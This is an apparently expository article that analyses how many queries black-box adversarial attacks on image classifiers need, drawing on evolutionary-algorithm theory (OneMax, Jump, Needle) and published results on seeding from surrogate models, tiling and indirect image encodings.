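For a million candidates, the simple formula gives 20 queries if each answer is yes or no, and two if each answer is a score with 1,000 possible values. An image attack that moves each of the 268,203 values up or down by the full limit has 2^268,203 candidates. If only one of them worked, finding it would take at least 268,203 yes-or-no answers, or about 26,900 scores with 1,000 possible values.

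QuEry Attack's median of 276 is far below both figures, mainly because many changes fool the model. If M of the N candidates are solutions, and the attacker doesn't know which, the bound falls to about log(N/M) / log r. When one candidate in 1,000 works, the bound is about ten yes-or-no answers, however large the search space is.

The counting bound is only a lower bound because it assumes that every answer is as informative as possible. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one candidate in a million only if each answer rules out half of those that remain. If each query can only test whether one candidate is the solution, a "no" rules out just that candidate, and the search takes about 500,000 queries on average. Scores have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a mutated image usually scores close to its parent, so most of the 1,000 possible values rarely occur.

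At the other extreme, one answer can reveal almost everything. Doerr describes a problem in which the solution is a hidden string of n bits, and each correct bit in a guess adds a different power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) to its score. The attacker can work out from the first score exactly which bits are wrong, fix them and solve the problem with the second query.

The bound also doesn't count the computation between queries. One of Doerr's examples is finding the largest group of nodes in a network that are all connected to one another, a problem with no known fast algorithm. For a network of 100 nodes, a search needs at most 4,951 queries. It can use 4,950 to check whether each pair of nodes is connected, work out the answer offline, however long that takes, and submit it with the last query. Query counts for attacks also leave out offline computation.

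### OneMax, where every correct bit counts

OneMax is the standard test problem in the theory of evolutionary algorithms. A candidate is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of bits that match a hidden target string. Here, the (1+1) algorithm starts from a random string and mutates it by flipping each bit with probability 1/n.

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) shows how to estimate the cost. If s bits are wrong, the chance of flipping one particular wrong bit and nothing else is

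(1/n)·(1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≥ 1/(en),

where e is about 2.718. The chance of making progress is therefore at least s/(en), and the average wait for it is at most en/s queries. Adding up these waits as s falls to 1 gives about e·n·ln n.

*Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more precise average:

e·n·ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2)·ln n + 0.5978.

For 1,000 bits this comes to about 16,900 queries. Fixing the last wrong bit takes about 2,700 of them, because nearly every mutation either fails to flip it or also flips a correct bit. For the same reason, a better starting string saves fewer queries than one might expect.

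A search that flips the bits one at a time and keeps each change that helps needs at most n + 1 queries, or 1,001 for 1,000 bits. According to Doerr, the best possible method needs between about n/log₂ n and 2n/log₂ n queries when n is large, which suggests 100 to 200 here. One method that comes close to this minimum queries random strings and then computes which target would explain all the scores.

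The (1+1) algorithm is so much slower partly because it uses only whether the child is worse than its parent, at most one bit of information per query. It also keeps no record of which positions it has tested. Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021) report in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* that a method needs at least on the order of n log n queries to solve OneMax if it makes each candidate by mutating a single earlier one and treats all positions and both bit values alike. Treating them alike is natural when nothing is known about them. Methods that combine two parents can solve the problem in a number of queries proportional to n, so crossover can help here in principle.

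### A single solution with no partial credit

Now suppose the target string has a fitness of 1 and every other string has a fitness of 0. Researchers call this problem Needle, after the needle in a haystack. No search can do better than trying the strings in any order without repeats, which takes (N + 1)/2 queries on average for N strings. With n bits, N = 2^n, so the average is 2^(n−1) + 0.5.

No evolutionary algorithm can do better, because all its candidates have the same fitness until it finds the target. Most would do worse, because they don't record every string they have tried and will sometimes repeat one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings. OneMax has the same strings and the same single solution, and is easier only because it gives partial credit for each correct bit.

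### A plateau around the solution

In some problems between these two cases, fitness guides the search most of the way and then stops helping. In Doerr's version of the Jump problem, fitness counts the correct bits, as in OneMax, but is 0 for any string with one to ℓ wrong bits. (Strings with almost every bit wrong also get 0.) The target is therefore surrounded by a plateau of candidates that look useless.

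The (1+1) algorithm climbs to a string with ℓ + 1 wrong bits and gets stuck. If it corrects one of them, the child has a fitness of 0 and the algorithm rejects it. To escape, it has to flip all ℓ + 1 wrong bits, and no others, in a single mutation, which takes about e·n^(ℓ+1) queries. The table gives approximate averages for the three problems, with ℓ = 1 for Jump. The Jump figures include only the final jump.

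| Problem and method | 20 bits | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax, (1+1) algorithm | 130 | 1,070 | 16,900 |
| Jump, (1+1) algorithm | 1,000 | 27,000 | 2.7 million |
| Needle, best possible method | 524,000 | 6 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^300 |

Jump is hard for the (1+1) algorithm but not very hard in itself. From a string at the edge of the plateau, an attacker can flip each bit in turn, restoring it afterwards. The fitness drops by one if the bit was correct and to 0 if it was wrong. After n queries the attacker knows every wrong bit and can correct them all at once, so 1,000 bits take about 1,000 queries from the edge instead of 2.7 million. The (1+1) algorithm makes many of the same tests but discards the results because those children are all worse than their parents.

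The number of queries a plateau adds therefore depends on how the search treats worse candidates. Wang, Zheng and Doerr found a similar effect on another test problem. Methods that keep one candidate and never accept a worse one need on the order of n³ queries there, while the Metropolis algorithm, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, needs only on the order of n². Accepting worse candidates doesn't help on Needle, where the plateau covers everything except the solution and has no edge that could guide the search.

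### How the cost grows with the number of dimensions

Pixel values can change by different amounts, so a search also has to choose how far to move. The simplest case for a (1+1) evolution strategy is a fitness that depends only on the distance R to the best point. In n dimensions, a random mutation of length d is typically almost all sideways, and moves only about d/√n towards or away from the best point. The sideways part also increases the distance by about d²/(2R). To make progress, d must therefore be no more than roughly R/√n, and a successful mutation then reduces the distance by only about R/n. Halving the distance thus takes a number of queries proportional to n.

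Methods that estimate a gradient have a similar problem. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. If the gradient is G, a step of the right length in the opposite direction lowers the loss by at least |G|²/(2β).

An attacker without the gradient can draw a random direction u from a standard normal distribution, use two queries to measure the slope G·u, and move by −η·(G·u)·u. For very small test changes, the average fall in the loss is at least

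η·|G|² − ½·β·η²·(n + 2)·|G|².

The factor n + 2 appears because a random direction spreads its length over all n dimensions. The best step size is η = 1/(β(n + 2)), which guarantees an average fall of

|G|² / (2β(n + 2)).

Each pair of queries therefore achieves 1/(n + 2) of the progress that a full gradient step guarantees. For an image of 268,203 values, matching one such step takes roughly 536,410 queries, almost the same as the 536,406 that ZOO would need to measure every value separately. Averaging several random directions improves each step but requires more queries per step, so the total number of queries barely changes as long as there are far fewer directions than dimensions.

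Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved a rate of this kind for a whole search. They assumed a smooth, convex loss, which has no local minima that could trap the search. To get within δ of the lowest loss from a starting distance R, their method needs on the order of nβR²/δ queries, while ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of βR²/δ gradients. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization*, studied convex problems in which the loss varies randomly between evaluations. They showed that in the worst case, methods that use only function values can't avoid this much dependence on dimension.

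Actual attacks don't follow this growth very closely. An image for Inception-v3 has about 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072, so it should take about 87 times as many queries if everything else were equal. At the same limit of 6/255, QuEry Attack took a median of 565 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier and 276 against Inception-v3, about half as many. The classifiers and datasets also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

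One likely reason is that a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change, and many small changes can add up to a larger effect, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. The search is slower at finding the best direction, but it also needs to find a smaller part of it. QuEry Attack also changes whole stripes and squares at once, so it searches among far fewer choices than there are pixel values.

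### How well these models describe neural networks

OneMax resembles a score-based attack on a model that is nearly linear within the perturbation limit. Moving each image value one way raises the margin and moving it the other way lowers it, so an attacker who always moves by the full limit has to get one bit right per value. Each correct choice improves fitness. Unlike in OneMax, some values matter much more than others, and in a real network the best direction for one value can depend on the other values.

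A more important difference is that OneMax requires every bit to be correct, while in the sign experiment by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, getting about 60% right was enough for most images. If the (1+1) algorithm starts with half of 268,203 bits correct and can stop at 60%, the waiting times from the OneMax analysis add up to at most about 163,000 queries, compared with 8.6 million for getting every bit right. Even 163,000 is hundreds of times QuEry Attack's median, which suggests how many queries its choice of patterns saves.

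Plateaus occur in real attacks, such as those caused by colour-depth reduction or label-only answers, but they usually have edges that the attacker can detect. If an attacker starts from an image with the target label, as in the Boundary Attack, the attacker can tell from the model's answer when a step has gone too far, much as a search algorithm can from the zeros in Jump.

Needle describes an attack well only when solutions are extremely rare and the attacker gets no feedback on partial progress. Untargeted attacks on images usually differ in both respects, because any wrong label counts as success and the model's scores provide some guidance. Targeted attacks have fewer solutions, and they become much closer to Needle when the target is a long output and the attacker learns only whether the entire output matches.

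When solutions are common, the size of the search space may not matter. If a fraction p of the patterns an attacker might try would fool the model, random guessing takes about 1/p queries on average, whether an image has 3,000 values or 300,000. The sign experiment suggests that p is very small for independent noise on each pixel, but it can be much larger for other patterns.

Doerr proves a related result for an attacker who doesn't know which of many possible models is the target. If the attacker has a list of 100 patterns and knows that every model is fooled by at least one of them, trying them in random order takes at most 50.5 queries on average, regardless of the number of pixels. An attacker who knows which model is the target and has already worked out a solution needs only one query. No list of striped patterns is guaranteed to work against every model, although QuEry Attack's first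 striped picture often fooled the model under a generous limit.

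## How many queries does a good starting population save?

In published attacks on image classifiers, starting from well-chosen candidates saves anywhere from about 80% of the queries to almost none. The saving depends a lot on how good the candidates are, but also on the search algorithm, because some algorithms benefit little from a head start. The effect of the algorithm is easiest to see on OneMax, where fitness is the number of correct bits.

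### Why a head start may save only half

*First Steps Towards a Runtime Analysis When Starting With a Good Solution* (Antipov, Buzdalov and Doerr, 2020) studies searches that begin with only D wrong bits out of n, compared with about n/2 for a random string. When D is √n, the (1+1) algorithm still needs about half as many queries as from a random string.

For a string of a million bits, a seed with √n wrong bits has 1,000 wrong and 99.9% right. The main term of the running time, e·n·ln n, gives about 37.6 million queries from a random string and 18.8 million from the seed. With the smaller terms included, the averages are closer to 35.7 million and 20.3 million, a saving of 43%.

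The seed saves so little because the last few bits take most of the time. With s of the n bits wrong, the next improvement takes about en/s queries. Going from 500,000 wrong bits to 1,000 takes about 15 million queries, or 31 per bit. The remaining 1,000 bits take about 20,000 queries each on average, and the last one takes 2.7 million. A seed with 99% of its bits right saves only about a quarter of the queries, and an even smaller share for longer strings.

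### An algorithm that makes better use of the seed

The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm gains far more from the same seed. It also keeps a single candidate, but each round has two stages. First it makes λ mutants by flipping the same number of random bits in each, about λ, and picks the fittest, even if it is worse than the parent. Then it makes λ children, which copy each bit from the chosen mutant with probability 1/λ and from the parent otherwise. The fittest child replaces the parent unless it is worse.

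With 1,000 wrong bits in a million, λ = 32 is a good choice. The chance that at least one of the 32 mutants corrects a wrong bit is roughly 64%. That mutant also spoils about 31 correct bits, but the others usually spoil 32, so it is selected. Each child takes on average one of the mutant's 32 changes, and the chance that some child takes only the useful one is about 31%. A round therefore succeeds about one time in five and uses 64 queries, so correcting a bit takes about 320 queries, compared with about 2,700 for the (1+1) algorithm. Correcting the last wrong bit takes about 10,000 queries with λ = 1,000, compared with about 2.7 million for the (1+1) algorithm.

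Antipov and colleagues prove that this algorithm needs at most on the order of √(nD) queries if λ is always √(n/d), where d is the current number of wrong bits. An attacker wouldn't know d, but the researchers prove the same bound for a version that raises λ after each failed round and lowers it after each success. In their experiments on strings of up to about four million bits, this self-adjusting version was the fastest algorithm they tried.

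For the seed with 1,000 wrong bits, √(nD) is about 32,000, but this leaves out constant factors. Extending the rough calculation above to all 1,000 bits gives a total of around 600,000 queries, which is still over thirty times fewer than the (1+1) algorithm needs.

The counting bound falls even more steeply. If the attacker knows D, the only possible targets are the strings that differ from the seed in exactly D places. With n + 1 possible scores per query, telling them apart takes at least

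log C(n, D) / log(n + 1)

queries, where C(n, D) is the number of ways to choose D positions out of n.

| For a million bits | Random start | Seed with 1,000 wrong bits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) algorithm, average queries | 35.7 million | 20.3 million | 43% |
| (1+(λ,λ)) algorithm, √(nD) without constants | 707,000 | 32,000 | 96% |
| Counting bound | 50,200 | 570 | 99% |

Antipov and colleagues note that the gap between the evolutionary algorithms and the best possible method is much larger with a good seed than with a random start. They suggest that better algorithms for seeded searches may exist. Querying random strings comes close to the bound, but working out a million-bit target from the scores could take an impractical amount of computation.

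The right settings also change with the seed. For a fixed λ, the formula of Antipov and colleagues gives about 5 for a random start and 83 for this seed. An attacker who adds a seed to an existing attack without changing anything else may therefore lose part of the benefit. GenAttack, for example, begins by adding random noise of up to the full limit to every value, which would destroy much of what a seed had right.

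### Attacks can stop earlier than OneMax

An adversarial example can work without every sign being right, so a good seed can save a larger share of the queries than the OneMax results suggest. If 60% correct signs are enough, as in the sign experiment by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, a seed with 55% correct would cut the (1+1) algorithm's estimated number of queries on an image of 268,203 values by 47%, from about 163,000 to 86,000. The same seed would save less than 1% of the queries needed to get every sign right.

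### Seeds from surrogate models

The most detailed measurements of seeding come from Hybrid Batch Attacks, by Suya and colleagues. To make a seed for each image, they ran a white-box attack on three surrogate models at once, then sent the result to the target model. If it fooled the target, the attack ended after one query. If not, they used it as the starting point for a score-based search, still measuring the perturbation limit from the original image.

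They tried this with two searches, NES and AutoZOOM, a more efficient successor to ZOO that estimates gradients from random directions. The attacks targeted the label that the model considered least likely, which makes the task especially hard. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, and averaged the results over five runs.

The table gives the number of queries per adversarial example found, including queries spent on images where the attack failed. The last column covers only images for which the surrogates' example didn't fool the target directly.

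| Dataset | Search | From the original image | From the seed | Saving | Saving when the seed alone failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 82% | 76% |
| MNIST | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 70% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 77% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 69% | 43% |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | 32% | 31% |
| ImageNet | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | 23% | 21% |

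On MNIST and CIFAR-10, about 63% of the seeds fooled the target immediately, which accounts for part of the saving. On ImageNet only 3.4% did, so almost all of the saving there comes from seeds that failed but were still better starting points than the original images.

Seeding also raised the success rate in every case where there was room for improvement. The largest gain was for NES on MNIST, from 77.5% to 89.2% under a cap of 4,000 queries per image.

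Suya and colleagues slightly overstate their results in the text. They write that the number of queries fell by at least a third in all the attacks on ordinary models, but on ImageNet it fell by 32% and 23%. They also give a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, which can't be right for these runs because the average query counts are higher than that.

### Choosing which images to attack

Some images take far fewer queries to attack than others. Among the ImageNet images whose seeds failed, the easiest tenth took NES an average of 1,522 queries, compared with about 14,800 for the whole set. An attacker who needs some adversarial examples but doesn't care which images they come from can save many queries by attacking the easy images first.

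Suya and colleagues prioritize images in two phases. First, they send the target one seed for every image, starting with the images whose seeds fooled the most surrogates in the fewest steps. Then they run the full search on the remaining images, starting with those whose seeds came closest to success. The second ranking needs no extra queries, because the target has already returned a score for every seed.

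This strategy used about 79,000 queries to find ten adversarial examples from a pool of 100 ImageNet images. Attacking the images in random order took about 286,000, and an attacker who knew the best order in advance would have needed about 35,000.

The largest saving came only partly from ranking the seeds. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, Suya and colleagues obtained ten adversarial examples from 1,000 images in about 20 queries, compared with 24,054 when they attacked the images in random order. But the random strategy ran a full search on each image before moving on to the next. When they sent only the seeds, one query each in random order, they needed about 101 queries to find ten that worked. Ranking therefore reduced the number of queries about fivefold, and the rest of the saving came from trying every seed once before starting any long search.

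This strategy is no help to an attacker who has to alter one particular image.

### Seeding with a whole population

NES and AutoZOOM start from a single image, whereas *PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) tests seeding in an evolutionary search that keeps a population. Its TGEA attack first evolves a population against a surrogate, which requires no queries to the target, and then uses that population to start the search against the target. This should help because two models trained for the same task often have similar decision boundaries, so candidates near one of the surrogate's boundaries should also be near one of the target's.

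PriSM also includes a second attack, SGSA, which uses the surrogate to guide the search rather than to seed it. SGSA uses saliency maps from the surrogate, at several scales, to direct the Square attack's changes. These maps mark the parts of an image that most affect the model's output.

Ntais and Avgerinos tested both attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and report that the attacks used 30–60% fewer queries than searches without a surrogate. SGSA saved more queries, while TGEA had higher success rates. Ntais and Avgerinos attribute this difference to SGSA concentrating on promising changes near the current image while TGEA explores more widely.

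These savings are plausible compared with those of Suya and colleagues, which were higher on the two small datasets and at or below the bottom of this range on ImageNet. But the range covers both PriSM attacks, so it doesn't measure the benefit of a seeded population alone. Attacks without a surrogate are also fairly easy to beat, since an attacker with a surrogate could at least send the target an example that fools the surrogate. Ntais and Avgerinos claim only that their attacks are competitive with the best existing hybrid attacks, which also use surrogates.

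TGEA's higher success rate makes its query savings harder to judge. Suppose one attack solves 90 images with an average of 500 queries. A better attack uses the same number of queries on each of those images and also solves five hard ones at 5,000 queries each. It averages 737 queries per success, so it looks less efficient even though it is at least as good on every image. Dividing all queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes avoids most of this problem.

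### When the surrogate is unlike the target

Seeds from an unsuitable surrogate save very few queries. Suya and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on robust classifiers, which are trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. On the robust CIFAR-10 model, seeds from ordinary surrogates reduced the number of queries by 3.8% for AutoZOOM and 0.7% for NES.

Replacing the three ordinary surrogates with two robust ones raised the share of seeds that immediately fooled the robust target from 10.1% to 40.7%, and raised the query savings to 20.5% for AutoZOOM and 32.1% for NES. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the same change reduced the savings from 77.1% to 35.7% for AutoZOOM and from 68.9% to 31.2% for NES. So the attacker needs surrogates that resemble the target, and robust surrogates aren't better in general. *RobustBlack* (2024), a test of black-box attacks against recent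 defences, also identifies the match in robustness between surrogate and target as a key factor in whether examples transfer.

An attacker may not know whether the target is robust, and using all five surrogates together didn't solve this problem. The resulting seeds fooled the ordinary target 63.5% of the time but the robust one only 9.5%. Suya and colleagues suspect that the white-box attack concentrates on the ordinary models in the group because they are easier to fool. They suggest trying different groups of surrogates on the first few images and continuing with whichever group works best.

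An attacker can also make the surrogates more like the target by retraining them on the target's outputs during the search, which takes no extra queries. On MNIST, this cut AutoZOOM's queries per adversarial example from 282 to 194. On CIFAR-10, it made the seeds worse and raised the number from 276 to 459. Suya and colleagues aren't sure why, but one explanation they offer is that a search produces many near-copies of the same few images, which make poor training data.

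### When the seed is a local optimum

A seed with high fitness can still be a bad place to start. Antipov and colleagues give the example of seeds from a simple hill-climbing search, which may be local optima, where every small change lowers fitness. The seeded search then has to escape a point that a search starting from random candidates might never go near. They argue this but don't measure how often it happens.

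Seeds from white-box attacks could have the same problem, because a white-box attack also climbs until it can't easily improve its result on the surrogate. Suya and colleagues counted how often the original image would have been a better starting point than the seed. This happened for at most 28 of 1,000 images on MNIST, and for 269 in the worst case, which was AutoZOOM against the robust CIFAR-10 model with ordinary surrogates. Some of those seeds may have been local optima and others may just have been further from a solution, but we can't tell from the count which were which.

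A seed's score on the target partly indicates how useful the seed will be. In the same robust CIFAR-10 experiment, attacking the images with the most promising seed scores first produced ten further adversarial examples in 1,248 queries, compared with 26,336 in random order. If high-scoring seeds usually made the search harder, this ordering would not have saved queries. An attacker can also use one extra query to score the original image, then start from either the seed or the original, whichever scores better.

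### When the seeds are too alike

A population search also needs its candidates to differ, because crossover between identical parents produces nothing new. If all the seeds are near-copies of one good image, the attack spends queries evaluating a whole population but searches much like an algorithm with a single parent.

This is a bigger problem for differential evolution, because its step sizes depend on the differences between members of the population. If all the members are identical, the search can't move. If they differ by at most 0.001 in each value, then with a scale factor of 0.5 no step changes any value by more than 0.0005. The population may eventually spread out again, but only slowly.

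Strong selection can undo the obvious remedy, mixing seeds with random candidates, within one generation. Suppose a GenAttack population has one seed that gives the target label a probability of 0.05 and five random candidates that give it 0.0001. With fitness values of −2.94 and −9.21 and a temperature of 1, the softmax picks the seed as a parent about 99% of the time. With the released code's lower temperature, it almost never picks anything else. Only the best candidate survives unchanged, so the random ones disappear and leave hardly any descendants.

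It is probably better to start with several different seeds of similar quality, for example by making each one on a different surrogate or from a different random start. TGEA, which evolves the whole population on a surrogate, can also produce such seeds if the evolution stops before the candidates become near-copies. Stopping earlier leaves more variety but weaker seeds, and the best compromise presumably depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target model.

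The savings in Hybrid Batch Attacks can't be used to judge this risk, because they were measured on NES and AutoZOOM, which don't keep a population that could lose its diversity. Suya and colleagues didn't test genetic attacks because the published query counts weren't competitive. The (1+(λ,λ)) algorithm avoids the problem by starting from a single seed and creating new variety in every round. It makes mutants that differ from the seed in many places, then copies back only a few of their changes.

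### What the seeds themselves cost

A query count leaves out the work of making the seeds. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) say that assessments should include the running time of the local attack.

The seeds in Hybrid Batch Attacks take a modest amount of computation to make. The white-box attack takes up to 100 gradient steps on three surrogates, or up to 300 gradient computations per image. Computing a gradient takes roughly as long as classifying three images, so the computation for a seed is equivalent to at most about 900 classifications on the attacker's own hardware. On ImageNet, the seeds save about 4,400 queries per adversarial example with NES and 14,300 with AutoZOOM. Seeding would be worthwhile there even if a local classification cost as much as a query, and normally it costs much less.

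On CIFAR-10 the savings are only about 750 and 930 queries, so the attacker would roughly break even on that pessimistic assumption. But the CIFAR-10 surrogates were small, simple networks that took much less compute to run than the target.

These figures assume that the attacker already has trained surrogates. Training them on public data takes computing time but no queries. If the attacker has to get the training labels from the target, labelling 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would take 50,000 queries. At the savings above, the attacker would have to attack between 54 and 67 images to save that many queries. This estimate assumes that the new surrogates are as good as the ones in the experiment, but Suya and colleagues note that surrogates trained on a target's outputs have had limited success against complex models.

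## How many queries does a smaller search space save?

A constraint, unlike a seed, limits what a search can ever reach. In published tests on image classifiers, constraints have cut queries by between about 25% and almost 90%, although the largest saving came partly from other changes.

### How a constraint can exclude every solution

A search that tries N candidates in random order, M of which are solutions, takes (N + 1)/(M + 1) queries on average to find a solution. A constraint therefore saves a useful number of queries only if it removes a larger share of the candidates than of the solutions.

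Suppose a linear model classifies an image of four pixels in a row. The attacker can move each pixel up or down by 0.1, which gives 16 possible patterns. The attack succeeds if it lowers the margin by more than 0.5. The pixels have weights of 4, 3, −2 and −1, where a positive weight means that raising the pixel lowers the margin. Raising the first two pixels and lowering the other two lowers the margin by 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.0. The attack also succeeds if only the third pixel or only the fourth moves the wrong way, so three of the 16 patterns are solutions.

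If the attacker always moves the first two pixels together and the last two together, only four patterns remain, including the best one. But if the weights were 4, −3, 2 and −1, the effects of the two pixels in each pair would partly cancel, and the best remaining pattern would lower the margin by only 0.2.

| Weights | Constraint | Patterns | Solutions | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either order | None | 16 | 3 | 4.25 |
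| 4, 3, −2, −1 | Pixels move in pairs | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4, −3, 2, −1 | Pixels move in pairs | 4 | 0 | Never succeeds |

An attacker who can't see the model's weights has to guess which case applies. For photographs, changing neighbouring pixels together is usually a good guess because their gradients tend to be similar.

### Evolving images for 1,000 classes

The choice of search space made a large difference in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which evolved images from scratch, with no original photograph or perturbation limit. The goal was to find images that a network would confidently assign to a class but that people would not recognize as that class. The target was AlexNet, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and an image's fitness for a class was the network's confidence in that class.

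Nguyen and colleagues compared two encodings, or ways of storing an image so that evolution can mutate it. The direct encoding stores three numbers (hue, saturation and brightness) for each pixel of a 256 by 256 image, or 196,608 numbers in total. Evolution starts from random noise and mutates each number independently.

The indirect encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that calculates each pixel's colour by passing the pixel's coordinates x and y through simple functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve applied to x makes the left and right halves of the image mirror each other, and a sine applied to y makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. The first CPPNs have no hidden nodes, so they have at most six connections between the two inputs and three colour outputs. Evolution changes the connections and functions and gradually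 adds nodes.

A single mutation of a CPPN can change the whole image in an orderly way, such as by narrowing all its stripes. With the direct encoding, the same change would take thousands of coordinated mutations. CPPNs make regular images far more likely than irregular ones, but because they can keep growing, they don't put a fixed limit on which images are possible.

Both searches used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the best candidate found so far for each of many goals, here the 1,000 classes. In each step, the algorithm mutates a random image from the archive and queries the classifier with the result. The classifier returns a confidence for every class, and the new image replaces the current best in each class where it scores higher, so one query can advance the search for any of the 1,000 classes. For example, if the best "starfish" so far scores 0.30 and the best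 "baseball" 0.12, a new image that scores 0.25 as a starfish and 0.15 as a baseball replaces only the baseball.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the general version of the algorithm. The user chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and the archive keeps the best robot for each combination. Mouret and Clune argue that a shared archive finds better candidates than separate searches because mutating a solution to one goal sometimes produces a good solution to another, and they cite a later experiment by Nguyen and others in support. However, Nguyen and colleagues report that searching for one class at a time gave the same results in the 2014 experiments, although they don't show the data. The archive therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between the encodings.

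With the direct encoding, the median confidence over five runs and all 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. With CPPNs, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as AlexNet's median confidence of 86.7% in the real photographs it classified correctly.

The direct search failed even though solutions existed for at least some classes. Nguyen and colleagues also used AlexNet's gradients to adjust the pixels directly, and for 20 example classes this produced images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence. The direct encoding can represent all of those images, so the difficulty, at least for these classes, was finding them.

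On MNIST, which has much smaller images, both encodings reached a median of 99.99% within 200 generations. The encoding mattered much more on the larger problem, as expected if pixel-by-pixel search gets harder with more pixels. But the classifiers also differed, and MNIST has only ten classes.

The mutation rate may also have handicapped the direct search. It started at 10% and halved every 1,000 generations. At first, a mutation changed about 19,700 numbers. From generation 15,000 on, it changed fewer than one on average, and in the last 1,000 generations about 96% of the children would have been copies of their parents. If the code followed this schedule, the last quarter of the run added very little, and a better schedule might have narrowed the gap. Nguyen and colleagues report generations instead of queries, so their results can't be converted into a number of queries saved.

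A defender can also learn to recognize regular patterns. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the ImageNet classifier with 9,000 evolved CPPN images as an extra class. When they repeated the CPPN search on the retrained classifier, the median confidence was only 11.7%. The classifier also put 45 of 70 CPPN images from another source into the extra class, so it had learned to recognize the general style and not just the images it had seen. Retraining was much less effective on MNIST, where the median confidence was still 99.15% for the fifteenth network in a series of retrained classifiers.

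### Coarser noise in GenAttack

Alzantot and colleagues also had trouble scaling GenAttack from small images to ImageNet. The plain version succeeded on all 100 images they tried against Inception-v3, with random targets and a perturbation limit of 0.05, but needed a median of 97,493 queries. An improved version also succeeded on every image and needed a median of 11,081 queries.

Part of the improvement came from evolving the noise at a lower resolution and enlarging it to fit the image using bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values. The paper gives the reduced size only as 96, presumably 96 by 96 pixels in three colours. The search would then cover 27,648 values instead of 268,203, about a tenth as many.

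The improved version also made GenAttack's mutations rarer and smaller when the search stopped improving. Each value started with a 50% chance of mutating, by up to 40% of the perturbation limit. Each time the best fitness failed to improve for 100 generations, both settings fell by a tenth, down to minimums of 10% and 15%, respectively.

The main comparison changes both the resolution and the mutation rate, so the nearly ninefold saving can't be attributed to resolution alone. In a separate test, Alzantot and colleagues found that the attack needed fewer queries with an adaptive mutation rate than with any of the fixed rates they tried, so the adaptive rate probably accounts for at least some of the saving. Against a version of Inception-v3 trained to resist transferred attacks, the two changes together cut the median number of queries from 163,995 to 21,966, a factor of about 7.5.

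### Tiling the image

Tiling is a simpler way to reduce resolution. The attacker divides the image into equal squares and adds the same noise to every pixel in a square. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had already used tiles to estimate gradients. *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) combined tiles with several evolution strategies.

They mostly used 30 or 50 tiles, apparently counted along each side of the image. With 50 tiles per side and three colours, an attack on Inception-v3 searches over 7,500 values, about 36 times fewer than without tiles. This also makes full CMA-ES practical, because its covariance matrix shrinks from 36 billion distinct entries to 28 million.

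How much tiling should help depends on how similar the gradients are within a tile. Suppose each tile has b pixels, and r is the average correlation between the gradients of two pixels in the same tile. If the gradient values are of similar size and average zero, moving whole tiles captures a share

(1 + (b − 1)·r) / b

of the squared gradient. A search with random directions makes progress in proportion to the squared gradient divided by the number of dimensions, and tiling divides that number by b. Progress per query therefore improves by a factor of about 1 + (b − 1)·r. With 36 pixels per tile and a correlation of 0.1, the search is 4.5 times as fast. With no correlation, tiling gains nothing.

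In the same example, the tiles capture only 12.5% of the squared gradient. The search moves faster but can't use the rest, so tiling may exclude some solutions.

### Several searches under the same tiling

Meunier and colleagues ran several search methods with the same tiles, which separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the constraint. The table covers untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 50 tiles per side, a limit of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. The medians include only successful attacks. The last column estimates the number of queries per success, assuming that every failed attack used all 10,000.

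| Search method | Success rate | Median queries | Queries per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 259 | 710 |
| CMA-ES with a diagonal matrix | 98.7% | 191 | 760 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy steps | 97.3% | 63 | 790 |
| (1+1) strategy, normal steps | 92.8% | 66 | 1,440 |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 149 | 3,860 |
| Plain random search | 38.2% | 5 | 16,700 |
| Powell's method | 7.3% | 4,076 | 132,000 |

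Plain random search, which draws each pattern independently of earlier ones, has by far the lowest median query count but fails on most images. It succeeded on about 19% of the images within five patterns, and the next 10,000 or so queries solved only another 19%. Tiled patterns are evidently good at fooling this classifier even without any search.

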